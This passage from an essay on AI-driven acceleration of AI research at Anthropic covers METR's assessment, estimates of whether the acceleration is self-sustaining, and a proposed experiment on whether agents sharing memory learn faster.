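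These figures come from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The figures also measure who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. The index doesn't measure whether the 30,000 agents share what they learn or start from scratch each day.

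METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

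METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this estimate. If the estimate is right, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Anthropic's own earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Mowshowitz reports that the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times. Infobae reports a figure of 1.7 times from the document that accompanied Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

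The result may exaggerate the real improvement, because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

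### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A doubling in the pace of AI progress can be a one-off gain or the start of a much larger acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if growth keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms leads AI to add z% to research labour. If each 1% of added labour raises the flow of new ideas by x%, and the better algorithms raise it by y% in other ways, the flow rises by about y + xz percent. Growth speeds up only if y + xz is greater than 1. If x and y are both 0.5, z has to be greater than 1.

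Nobody has measured z directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Their estimate has three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling the effort seems to be enough to triple the efficiency.
2. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
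3. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points must therefore roughly triple research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. If staff were only twice as productive, for example, the gain would be about 4% per point.

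But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, the gain would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5.

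It almost certainly doesn't mean that. The 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a whole company's. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

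METR's doubling could occur even if the acceleration can't sustain itself. Anthropic was using more computing power and more AI labour as its progress sped up, and the pace might fall back if those inputs stopped growing. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Mowshowitz goes further, saying a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

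A narrow acceleration is also possible. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms, where software can score the results, without becoming much better at work that software can't score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They suggest it could broaden if such systems discovered how to update their weights efficiently while they work. Continual learning would then be a result of the acceleration rather than its cause.

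### An experiment that would isolate sharing

None of these figures measures how much AI systems gain by learning from one another. A researcher with a better assistant would work faster even if AI instances never shared information, and METR's interviewees said that AI mostly speeds up Anthropic's research by assisting people. Better models, more agents and more computing power per agent would all raise the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that an earlier acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

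A company that runs thousands of agents could directly measure the effect of sharing. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and note that the experiment would be cheaper with AI labour. To test cultural learning, a company could keep labour and computing power the same and vary which agents can learn from one another.

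Suppose it sets up ten groups of agents that all run from the same weights, and gives them the same kinds of research problem for six months. In five groups, the agents share a memory. In the other five, each agent keeps its own notes and can't see anyone else's. Three rules would make the comparison fair:

- **Equal cost.** Every group has the same total computing budget, and sharing comes out of it. If writing, searching and reading shared notes uses 20% of the budget, the pooled groups have 20% less for everything else.
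- **New problems.** Each month the company tests every group on problems that no agent has seen, so that looking up an old answer doesn't help.
- **Whole groups as the unit.** One early discovery or shared mistake can affect everybody in a pool, so a pool of a thousand agents counts as one result.

The change over time would be more informative than the average. If pooling only saves agents from repeating work, the pooled groups might solve 1.5 times as many problems every month. If their knowledge builds on itself, the ratio should grow, perhaps from 1.2 in the first month to 3 in the sixth. If sharing narrows their search, they might start ahead and end up behind. Replacing the model halfway through would also show whether a group keeps what it has learned when the weights change.

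A large AI company could afford this. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, nine agents cost about $18,000 over five days. At that rate, ten groups of nine would cost about $6.5 million for six months. Groups of 100 and 1,000 agents would help to show whether the benefit of adding agents follows Jones's equation or Henrich's logarithm. But a group of 1,000 would cost about 110 times as much as a group of nine, so the company would probably have to run the largest groups for weeks rather than months.
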